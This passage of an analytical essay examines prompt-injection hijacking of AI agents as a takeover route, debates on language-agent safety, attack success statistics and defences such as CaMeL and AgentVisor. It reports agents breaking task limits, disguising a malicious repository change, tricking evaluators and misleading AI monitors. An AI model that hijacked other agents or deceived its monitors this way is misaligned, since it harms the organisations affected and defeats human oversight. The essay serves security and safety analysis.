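The two routes could also combine, because a misaligned AI could write the injection itself. This would answer most of the objections to hijacking as a route to takeover. The attacker would then want power rather than money. Its aim would outlast each hijacking, and it could write a new injection when defenders blocked an old one. It could also direct far more agents than any criminal group.

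A misaligned AI might have little access of its own but be able to send email. If it can hijack agents that read outside messages at a bank, a cloud provider and a power company, it can use their permissions, even if the agents are well aligned. The warning by Gleave and colleagues about misaligned AIs already at large covers a case like this.

The evidence that models would try this is thin. Hammond and colleagues trained a model on documents about prompt injection, but it only occasionally tried an injection on the model scoring its work. OpenAI reports that the models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes printed output intended to trick automated evaluators. The recruiters on the message board come closer to the imagined case, since they were AI systems that persuaded others to give up their tasks. But they did it to pass a test, and the agents they persuaded were already cheating and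 were mostly copies of the same model. The incident doesn't show that a misaligned agent could recruit another company's well-behaved agent.

METR's investigation suggests a related danger in using AI to monitor other AI systems. One agent had disguised a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository as a harmless test. The AI that reviewed the record failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer thought the concern might be overstated, partly because the agent had approval from the others on the board. METR saw no sign that either reviewer was lying, and nobody had written the records to influence them. A misaligned AI that deliberately wrote its records to influence its monitors might mislead them more effectively.

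If a misaligned AI used prompt injection to hijack other agents, takeover would still need an AI with aims of its own, as this view holds, but it might need only one. A company that had aligned its own agents perfectly could still lose control of them to somebody else's AI. How much the misaligned AI would gain from injection depends on its other abilities. The Hugging Face agents got in through exposed passwords and ordinary software flaws, and an AI that good at hacking may seldom need injection. Injection would help it most against an organisation whose software is hard to break into but whose agents still read mail from strangers.

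## The case that goals written in plain language make agents safer

If takeover requires an AI with lasting aims of its own, developers might lower the risk by building agents whose aims anyone can read and change. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made this case in 2023, when agents built on language models were still new. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, they argue that an agent that keeps its goals as sentences in a file is much easier to align than one that picks them up in training. But a stranger might also be able to change such an agent's goal with a single sentence.

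### Goals in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use "language agent" for a narrower class than the agents described so far. A language model does the reasoning, and the program around it keeps files of sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The agent records a summary of what it observes, then uses the model to make a plan from its stored beliefs and desires.

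Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with such agents in 2023. Each resident had a written backstory and a "memory stream" that stored its experiences. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him. By evening everyone in town was talking about his chances.

The philosophers claim that this design eases three problems, two of which Carlsmith describes as weaknesses in training. One of these two is reward misspecification, where training rewards a flawed proxy for the intended goal. Researchers tried to teach a program to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. With a language agent, one can write "put the red bricks on the blue ones", and the model interprets this as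 an instruction to stack the bricks, not flip them.

In one example of goal misgeneralization, a program trained on mazes learns to look for green arrows instead of exits. Another program learned to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When researchers moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests, it collected far more keys than it could use. A language agent that knows keys are only for opening chests should stop when it has enough.

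The last problem is uninterpretability. People usually can't tell from the numbers inside a neural network why it did something, so they have trouble predicting what it will do next. By contrast, they can read a language agent's goals and plans. The model that writes those plans is still opaque, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that we understand people's reasons even though their neurons are opaque too.

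The forum post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* also considers improvements in such agents good for safety, but it is much more cautious. It tentatively guesses that better agent designs do more good than harm overall, and it strongly discourages speeding up their development as a way to make AI safer.

### A tenfold cut in the risk

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate the benefit by starting from Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. They assume that people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. That leaves four of Carlsmith's six conditional probabilities. They then work through a large and a modest reduction.

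| Claim | Carlsmith | Large cut | Modest cut | Effect of language agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similar unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 | Developers can state goals and limits in plain language |
| Some systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 | Fewer inputs have this effect |
| The power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses power | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 | People, or weaker AI systems, can read the plans and disable the agent |
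| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | None |
| All four together | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% | |

They conclude that the risk should fall by about one order of magnitude, which would bring it to roughly 1%. Their two examples give different cuts, a large one of 200-fold and a modest one of about fivefold. They offer the numbers only as illustrations and admit that they find precise probabilities hard to assign. The cuts also include their judgement that developers will mostly choose this design because it is more capable, easier to use and easier to explain than its rivals.

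The two biggest reductions both depend on the written goals and plans governing what the agent does. If the goals and plans don't govern it, both probabilities go back up.

### Where a hijacked agent fits

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a misalignment catastrophe, in which humans lose control of an AGI, from a malicious actor catastrophe, in which humans deliberately use an AGI to cause the catastrophe. Their estimate covers only the first kind.

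Suppose an injection on a supplier's web page causes a shipping company's agent to start taking over accounts at other companies. The shipping company has lost control of its agent, but the agent has no aims of its own. A stranger is using it deliberately but may only want money. If the result were a catastrophe, it would fit neither definition well.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a system fully aligned if it has an acceptably low probability of power-seeking behaviour, and they don't require the behaviour to come from the system's own goals. By that definition, an agent that strangers could easily direct to seek power would not be fully aligned, so the first two probabilities in the table should fall by less than tenfold. If hijacking is instead counted under malicious actors, the tenfold cut can stand, but it leaves out a danger that the design itself may increase.

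The multiplication makes this omission easy to miss. When the first probability falls to 0.04, the other 96% of cases drop out of the calculation as if they were safe. In those cases developers can, without much extra difficulty, build an agent that doesn't seek power on its own account, but a stranger might still hijack it.

The second probability falls because fewer possible inputs would cause an agent to seek power. That helps against accidents, but an attacker searches for the inputs that remain. In his work on the security of AI systems, Christiano preferred to measure how hard bad inputs are to find rather than how common they are. Halving the number of bad inputs does little to stop an attacker who can still easily find the rest.

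The model's common sense also helps a hijacker, because an agent that can work out what a one-line request from its user requires can do the same with an attacker's. The Smallville design has a further weakness, because it stores plans and observations in the same memory stream. If an agent records a stranger's sentence as an observation, the model may reread it when making its next plan. Locking the file that holds the agent's goals would not prevent this.

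Readable plans help defend against hijacking. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having GPT-4 grade every plan for how well it serves the goal and how dangerous it is, and stopping the agent if a plan fails. A step that sends files to an unknown address would look odd in a plan to summarise the morning's mail.

This check works only if the plan reveals what is influencing the agent. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that language models sometimes explained an answer without mentioning a hint in the prompt that had influenced it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4, and that the models in language agents "would not be given biased prompts". The second reply fails when an agent reads text from strangers, because an attacker can supply the biased prompt.

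### Wei Dai's question about attacks

Wei Dai raised this issue in a comment when Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their paper on the Alignment Forum in 2023. He recalled that Christiano had worried about "attacks" on the underlying model while working on a scheme somewhat similar to language agents, and had proposed solutions with significant drawbacks. Dai saw no similar discussion of language agents and asked whether that was reasonable.

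Christiano proposed that no single copy of a model should have to read a whole message from outside. Each copy would handle a small part, a single word if necessary, and pass on an abstract description of it. A phrase that made the model misbehave might then never reach any copy intact. This would take far more computation than reading the message directly, and Christiano later concluded that it could not work on its own. The language agents of 2023 had no comparable defense.

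One of the two philosophers answered that information security was important, but that as far as he could tell it mattered equally for language agents and for agents trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding behaviour that succeeds). This doesn't quite answer Dai, because information security usually means keeping intruders out of a computer system, and Dai was asking about text that the model reads as part of its normal work.

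The claim of independence is also doubtful. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have exploitable weaknesses too, as KataGo's defeats at Go showed. But KataGo's opponent could only make it play badly, whereas an attacker who gets past a language agent's defences can give it any goal that can be put into words.

Dai had also asked how language agents would cope as the world changed and the model's training data went out of date. The reply was that browser plugins might supply current information. They might, but they would also bring in web pages written by strangers.

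### Yum's objection

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions, but thinks this could be bad because it also becomes easier to align AI with intentions that are likely to cause harm. People with such intentions are then more likely to build harmful systems. Yum concludes that language agents will probably do more harm than good, though he calls his support for this last step speculative.

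He argues that some harms, such as extinction through an engineered disease, would be permanent, while none of the benefits guarantees humanity's survival. Criminals can also skip the tests and approvals that delay a medical tool, and causing harm is generally easier than sustaining a benefit. He compares the situation to Bostrom's thought experiment about what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make.

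Yum even counts interpretability as a danger. A powerful organisation might hesitate to use AI to develop a bioweapon for fear of an error. If it could read the AI's plans, it might feel safe enough to go ahead.

Yum's argument is mainly about people who build or run their own agents and choose the agents' goals from the start, though he also discusses hackers who steal or corrupt AI systems and lists vulnerability to adversarial attacks among the possible harms. Hijacking would extend his argument to people who have no agent at all. Yum already rejects the remedy of letting only responsible people use language agents, and hijacking gives another reason to doubt it. An agent run by a responsible hospital or bank would be an attractive target because it probably has valuable permissions.

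In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, his reply to Yum, Kirk-Giannini accepts that malicious use is a serious danger and says that he and Goldstein set it aside on purpose. He objects to how Yum counts benefits and harms. Yum's table lists good outcomes, such as cancer detection and better schooling, and bad ones, such as surveillance and cyberattacks. Kirk-Giannini replies that most of these would happen anyway as computer vision and language models improved. He argues that an alignment strategy should get credit or blame only for the difference it makes, compared with AI research continuing at its normal rate without one.

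The table also leaves out the misalignment catastrophe that language agents are meant to prevent. Yum would have to show that easier alignment adds more expected harm from malicious use than it removes from AI that escapes control. He comes closest when he says that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, as when a virtual assistant gave an unhelpful answer about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini points out that people who fear misalignment are thinking of agents that competently do something nobody intended.

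This is a good reply to Yum's table, but it works less well against hijacking, because that weakness comes at least partly from letting text set the agent's goal. If language agents cut the risk of a misalignment catastrophe from 10% to 1%, they would still make the world safer overall unless hijacking and other misuse added nine percentage points or more. Neither side estimates how much risk these would add. Someone who expects limited permissions to contain the damage from hijacking would estimate that it adds almost none.

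Since 2023, companies have built agents that take written goals and read the open web because such agents are useful, and they would have done so without any theory of alignment. Adopting the language agent strategy today would therefore add little new risk of hijacking, but it would also add less safety than it seemed to in 2023.

### Obeying the user and ignoring a stranger

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine the wider conflict that Yum identified. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one might let the people who control it do the same. They see this as a contingent trade-off to be studied empirically, not a conceptual dilemma. They think some alignment methods could in principle avoid making misuse easier, but that many current methods plausibly do make it easier. They recommend more robust systems, methods for controlling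 AI and, above all, good governance.

The trade-off is weaker for hijacking than for misuse. A malicious operator is the person the agent is supposed to obey, so a more obedient agent is more useful to them. A hijacker is an outsider, and an agent that served its user perfectly would refuse to help. Competent office workers change their plans when their manager tells them to, but ignore the same request from an unknown caller. Similarly, an agent's goal can be written in plain English even if only some people are allowed to write it.

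Current models are much worse at this than office workers because, as Ye and colleagues found, they tend to judge who is speaking by how the text sounds and not by its label. Better training or designs that keep trusted and untrusted text apart might fix that.

Part of the trade-off would remain even then, because users often want other people's words to change what their agent does. Someone might ask an agent to install a program by following the instructions on its website, or to deal with whatever the landlord asks for in the latest email. The agent then has to take instructions from someone other than its user, within limits that the user has probably never spelled out. An agent that refused all such instructions would be much harder to hijack, but it couldn't do either job. The more a user delegates in this way, the less useful a strict agent becomes.

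### Agents since 2023

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered the worry that a future model might develop its own goals and secretly pursue them while it was supposed to be planning, for example, a Valentine's Day party. They found this unlikely because of how developers built agents in 2023. Nobody told the model that its answers controlled an agent. Its parameters also stayed fixed while the agent ran, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

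Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader challenged this assumption. The reader argued that developers already adjusted models based on how they behaved on fairly long tasks, which in effect informs a model that it will be running an agent. The reader added that developers would probably train models specifically for agents, and that goal misgeneralization would then return because a model could learn habits in training that worked badly elsewhere.

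Kirk-Giannini replied that such a system would be "quite different from a language agent". He and Goldstein had claimed only that some ways of building language agents are safer, and the existence of less safe ways didn't refute that. The reader pointed out that their risk estimate also assumed people would choose the safer ways, and thought it more likely that other systems would be more useful or profitable.

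The reader's prediction has held up well. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks with tools, and the prompts they write for agents describe those tools. A current model therefore has plenty of evidence that its output controls an agent. Its parameters usually still don't change while it works, but training has already shaped how it approaches a task.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected that developers could restrain an agent with written limits such as "Do not harm humans". In the Hugging Face incident, a useful test of this expectation, many of OpenAI's agents knowingly broke the written limits of their task, even though no outsider had changed their instructions.

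Still, the written instructions may have mattered a good deal. When OpenAI repeated the exercises, the models almost stopped breaking into other systems. But OpenAI had changed both the standing instructions and the surrounding software, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

The incident partly supports the claim about interpretability. Investigators could read the agents' reasoning well enough to work out afterwards why most of the agents had joined the attack. But OpenAI didn't conclude that its own agents were responsible until nine days after the attack began. One of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's biggest reductions is for how easily people could detect and disable a dangerous agent, and that requires someone to read the agent's plans in time.

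An agent's immediate task is still mostly written in readable text, which is why injection works. Its parameters, which people can't read in the same way, heavily influence how persistently it pursues the task, which limits it respects and whose text it treats as an instruction. Today's agents therefore combine the two designs that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wanted developers to choose between. An attacker can write a goal that the agent then pursues with a persistence it may have learned through reinforcement learning.

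Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested that the safest path might be to leave the model's reasoning at about the level of GPT-4 and give agents longer memories and better tools for acting on the world. Developers have improved the models as well. Holding the models back might have reduced the danger of an AI with its own hidden plans, but it would have done less to prevent hijacking. A longer memory gives injected text more places to persist, and better tools let a hijacker do more.

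## How often hijacking succeeds, and whether defences can make it rare

How much these arguments matter in practice depends on how often an attacker can redirect an agent. If one attempt in three works, nobody should let an agent read the open web while it has access to anything valuable, but if only one in a million does, operators can reasonably spend their time on other problems. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates for a single model can differ more than tenfold, because they depend on who attacked it, what the attackers knew and what the researchers counted as an attempt.

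### Two public competitions

Much of the best evidence comes from competitions that pay people to attack agents. The security company Gray Swan ran one in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support, and contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. The contestants succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed in every setting.

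Some contestants attacked as the agent's user, while others hid instructions in data that the agent would read. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of cases and direct requests in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. These rates are per session, which may be why they are much higher than the overall success rate of 3.4% per attempt.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Gray Swan competition, which tested only indirect injection. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the contestant controlled the text of a marketing email in the inbox. To succeed, the contestant had to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read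 and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no hint of what it had done.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They would have been higher without the concealment rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the other criteria. The most robust models carried it out in 1 to 3% of attempts.

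Unlike a real attacker, the contestants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, and they warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. But the contestants had only one turn, so they couldn't follow up on a partial success. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning before answering, which may have made them easier to hijack. When the researchers later compared two versions of the model Kimi K2, old attacks worked on 35% of tries without reasoning and 30% with it.

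The second competition counted attempts differently from the first and usually required concealment, so its lower rates don't show by themselves that models had improved or that injection became much rarer between 2025 and 2026.

In both competitions, more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In 2025, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. In 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 did about equally well on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all 13 models, the correlation between capability and vulnerability was weak (−0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance, though larger Claude models did resist better than smaller ones. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and how its developer trained it than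 on capability. If so, developers can make successful injections rarer by working on the problem, but they can't expect other progress to solve it.

### Figures for newer models

Companies also report injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, includes results on a benchmark it developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and the control of graphical interfaces, and uses 1,130 attacks that work in many situations. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had nearly perfect scores.

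Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the main results, which give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

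A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. This is a real improvement within a few months, and the gap between companies is large. But Anthropic published the comparison, and its own models came out best. A ready-made collection of attacks also measures how a model copes with known attacks, not with attacks written specifically for it. After the 2026 competition, Gray Swan gave each company the attacks that had worked on that company's models, so a company can train its next model on similar examples.

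Anthropic's browser tests used people instead of a fixed collection of attacks. VentureBeat reports that professional attackers tested Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. According to the article's headline, they hijacked the browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. In a separate coding test, an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the rate for Opus 5 in the browser fell to zero across 129 scenarios.

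Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an impressive result. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker might use, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be compatible with it at the 95% confidence level. Attackers don't pick scenarios at random, so their success rate could be higher.

Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, is the best example of how much the measured success rate of hijacking depends on the test. Its results come from the 2026 competition, a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks (reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*), and an automated attacker that Anthropic used on its browser agent. That attacker adapted its approach and had 100 attempts in each environment.

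| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 2026 competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Rerun of 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model in the competition | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, ten attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser attacker, model alone, per attempt | 8.0% |
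| Anthropic's browser attacker, with its newest safeguards, per attempt | 1.4% |

All of these figures are for the same model, so a claim that an agent resists 99% of attacks means little without details of the test. The last two lines also show how much the software around a model can help. The new safeguards cut the rate by more than four fifths, while the previous version had cut it only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Anthropic says that even a rate of about 1% is a meaningful risk and that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

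### What a low rate means to a persistent attacker

An attacker can usually try more than once, and sending another email costs almost nothing. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects any other. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.5%, the lowest rate in the 2026 competition, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts, and about a 99% chance in 1,000. If p is 0.2%, the rate for Opus 5, the chance in 1,000 attempts is still about 86%. Security engineers are therefore less impressed than other people by a defence that stops 99.5% of attempts.

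The formula overstates the danger, though, because attempts aren't independent. A single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 5, the formula predicts about 3% within 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2%.

Averaging across tasks explains at least part of the difference. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in five tasks and no chance in another five. The average chance is 5%, for which the formula predicts near-certain success after 100 attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed in the first five tasks and never in the others, so the true success rate is about 50%. More generally, when p varies between tasks, the average result can't exceed what the formula gives for the average p, because the curve 1 − (1 −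 p)^k flattens as p rises.

Nobody hijacked Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the 2026 results, although contestants made about 12,000 attempts on the model overall. This helps a defender whose agent does only the tasks that are harder to attack. But it is difficult to tell in advance which tasks are safe, and an attacker can look for the others.

Attempts are also not independent, because attackers can use what they learn from failures to improve later attempts. In the 2026 competition, contestants kept succeeding against each model at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that they were running out of ideas. The rate jumped for a few models once contestants found an approach that worked and reused it. One contestant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only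 small changes in wording.

An attack that has worked once is far more likely to work again than a new one is to work at all. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded. The 0.5% rate therefore describes attempts to find a working injection better than it describes later uses of one. An attacker can search for one using their own account with the same model, then send the victim only the injection that worked. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre recommends monitoring for repeated failed attempts, but the victim would then have little to detect. The company that runs the model might still notice the attacker's earlier attempts.

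Practice doesn't guarantee success, because the victim's agent will have different instructions, tools and earlier messages. But attacks that break the strongest model often work on others, including those from other companies. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so practising on a weak model that anyone can download is little help against a strong one.

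The outcomes of attempts on different users are also linked. If 1,000 people use the same agent and each faces a 0.5% chance of hijacking, the expected number of victims is five. If the outcomes were independent, the actual number would usually be close to five. If one text worked either on everyone or on no one, the expected number would still be five, but there would be a 0.5% chance of 1,000 victims at once and otherwise none. The real degree of correlation is somewhere between these cases and can't be determined from the average success rate alone. It makes little difference over time for ordinary fraud, but it matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, because many simultaneous failures are harder to recover from than the same number spread over several years.

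### Defences that attackers learned to beat

Researchers have published many ways to protect a model, such as rewording its instructions, training it on known attacks or adding a second model to detect suspicious text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One training method had let through 2% of attacks on a standard benchmark but let through 96% of the adapted attacks. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also invited more than 500 people to attack the defences, and the human attackers succeeded in every case evaluated.

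Nicholas Carlini, one of the main authors, had seen the same thing happen with image classifiers. From about 2013, researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and they called such pictures adversarial examples. Leading conferences published one defence after another, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such pictures. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence has to be tested against attackers who know how it works and have time to adapt to it. Even then, passing the test cannot prove that the defence is sound. They think researchers testing language models have forgotten this and now evaluate defences less rigorously than image researchers did a decade ago.

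Training image classifiers on a fixed set of altered pictures gave little protection, but generating new attacks throughout training made them meaningfully more robust to the types of attack covered. AI companies could train models against newly generated injections in the same way, and the improvement in recent models suggests that better training can achieve a good deal. But injections are more varied than small changes to a picture, and people still find ones that automated attackers miss.

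Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, which a defender could call an unrealistic standard. A defence that a skilled and patient attacker can break can still stop most others, and the researchers themselves think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. This is a fair defence of filters for a shop or an ordinary mailbox. It is less convincing for an agent with access to a power grid, because the people most likely to attempt a catastrophe through it include governments, which have the skill and time to break such defences.

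In December 2025 OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder recalled in its report on the browser results for Opus 5. Those results are consistent with the admission, because they cover one agent in a limited set of scenarios, while OpenAI was talking about eliminating the problem altogether. An operator who needs more protection than a low rate of successful attacks has to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

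### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

Some designs aim to stop injected text from changing what an agent does, even if the text fools the model. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. It divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out instructions one at a time.

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's mail. CaMeL's privileged model reads the request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that fetches the new messages, has each one summarised and displays the result. The interpreter runs the program. At the summarising step, it passes the messages to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text. If the tenth message contains a request for the user's files, it may completely fool the quarantined model, and the summary may contain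 nonsense. But the program has no step that sends anything, and neither the message nor the quarantined model can add one.

Suppose instead that the user asks the assistant to send the accounts to the address in the accountant's latest email. The program now has to include a sending step and take the address from a message that a stranger may have forged. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help, because the attacker only needs to change a value within it. CaMeL therefore also has the interpreter enforce rules based on capabilities, an approach related to the remedy Hardy proposed for the confused deputy. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and what the program may do with it, and it can refuse to send private files to an address found in an unverified email. Somebody has to write those rules, and a strict rule would also stop the user from sending the accounts to a real accountant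 who had just changed address.

This kind of protection holds however many times an attacker tries, unlike a defence that only makes each attempt unlikely to succeed. If the program contains no sending step, no injection can add one. The guarantee depends on the interpreter and its rules being correct, but those are ordinary software, which engineers know how to inspect.

CaMeL's developers tested it in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. The tools there are named for what they do, such as "send a message", so a model can plan with them in advance. A web browser offers only actions like clicking and typing. A click on the same spot may open a product page or pay for the product, depending on what is on the screen, and the agent often can't see the next button until it has pressed the previous one.

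### Compile-and-execute for web agents

In *Position* (2026), Piet, Chow and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose extending the idea to the web. Most web agents choose each action just after reading a page that may include reviews, comments and advertisements from strangers. Under the proposed approach, called compile-and-execute, an agent would write the whole program before running it.

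The method requires each website to have an interface that lists everything a user can do there as a named function, such as searching the catalogue or adding an item to the basket. Given the user's request and the descriptions of these functions, a model writes a program and tests it on invented data. Nothing from the live site reaches the model while it does this. The program can't change once it starts. Text from the site may fill in a price or determine which of two existing branches the program follows. A quarantined model may also interpret a review, but its answer must fit a format the program specifies.

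Piet and colleagues distinguish attacks that make an agent do something outside its task, such as emptying the user's bank account, from attacks that influence the result of the task itself. Compile-and-execute prevents the first kind by design, but the second remains possible. If a shop owner tells the agent to delete negative reviews, a reviewer might trick the quarantined model into misjudging which reviews are negative. An agent that approves changes to a program after a model has checked them could approve a malicious change, so an attacker who stays within the plan can still do serious harm if the plan includes a powerful action.

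Six annotators reviewed the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark with simulated shops, forums and other sites. They judged that a fixed program with no language model could do 81% of the tasks, that the other 19% would need a quarantined model to interpret text, and that none required the agent to make a new plan. Nobody ran an agent to test these judgements, which assume that every site has a complete interface. The interface of WebArena's forum covers only 33% of that site's 129 tasks.

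The finding that no task needed replanning may also reflect the kind of tasks in WebArena more than what people want from agents. A benchmark needs tasks with a clear request and a result that a computer can check, and such tasks are the easiest to plan in advance.

The proposal also leaves out some attackers. It assumes website owners are trustworthy, because attacking their own customers would damage their reputations. That seems reasonable for a large shop, but Franklin and colleagues worry about sites that show visiting agents a different page from the one people see. If a developer has a model build a missing interface by exploring the live site, a comment on that site could corrupt the interface and affect every program that later uses it. Piet and colleagues recommend checking each interface before use, but say that how to do this across many changing sites is an unsolved problem.

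### Checking each action as it comes

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its actions one by one, but puts a second model, called the visor, between the agent and its tools. The visor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a short record of earlier actions, but not the web pages and emails themselves. Before each tool call, it checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's request and whether details such as the recipient match what the user said. If any check fails, the visor returns an explanation and the agent gets one chance to choose again.

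With that second chance to correct themselves, agents facing indirect injection completed 67% of their users' tasks, compared with 13% when the visor only blocked actions. Overall, Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% and a 1.45% loss in usefulness. When nobody was attacking, the visor made tasks take about 1.4 times as long. In the hardest of their tests on indirect injection, a GPT-4o agent followed 45% of the attacks with no defence and 0.69% with the visor.

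This takes far less work than rebuilding websites, and it works with existing agents. But the protection is probabilistic, like a filter's, because the visor is a language model that can misjudge an action. The tests mostly used well-known, handwritten attacks. Only one test used attacks that targeted the visor. The injected text told it to ignore its security check, and none of these attacks succeeded. An attacker who knew about the visor would probably try to make the harmful action look like a natural part of the user's task. Five of the eight defences that Ying and colleagues compared with AgentVisor are among the 12 that Nasr and colleagues broke, and most of those 12 also had near-zero reported attack success rates at first.

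Such an attacker might be able to exploit two features of the design. The record of earlier actions includes brief summaries of what the tools returned, which an attacker's text could influence. In the procedure Ying and colleagues describe, the agent also carries out its corrected action without a second check. Their experiments suggest that this rarely matters with ordinary attacks. An injection written to prepare the agent for a first refusal would be a harder test.

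### Tasks that need a new plan

Designs that fix the plan in advance can't serve a user who wants the agent to find out what to do by reading. Piet and colleagues give the example of an agent that must read its user's emails and complete every action item in them. The agent can't plan those actions before it opens the emails. The same problem arises when it must follow a website's installation instructions or deal with whatever the landlord asks for.

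Fixed programs also handle surprises poorly. If the user types "furnture" by mistake, the program may search for the misspelling, find nothing and stop, whereas an ordinary agent would notice the empty page and correct the spelling. Piet and colleagues accept that ordinary agents are better for open-ended exploration, sites that change often and work across many sites. When a program fails, they suggest that the system stop and ask the user, or that the model write a new program from a simple error code without seeing any text from the site. As a last resort, the system could let the agent choose its actions freely, but only with the user's consent and with fewer permissions, such as read-only access.

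Limits on permissions, like the cap on the shop agent's refunds, are therefore the main protection left for tasks where a fixed plan won't work. An agent that handles the landlord's email could have permission to read the lease and reply to the landlord, but no access to the bank. An injection in the landlord's message might then produce a foolish reply or reveal something in the lease, but it couldn't move money.

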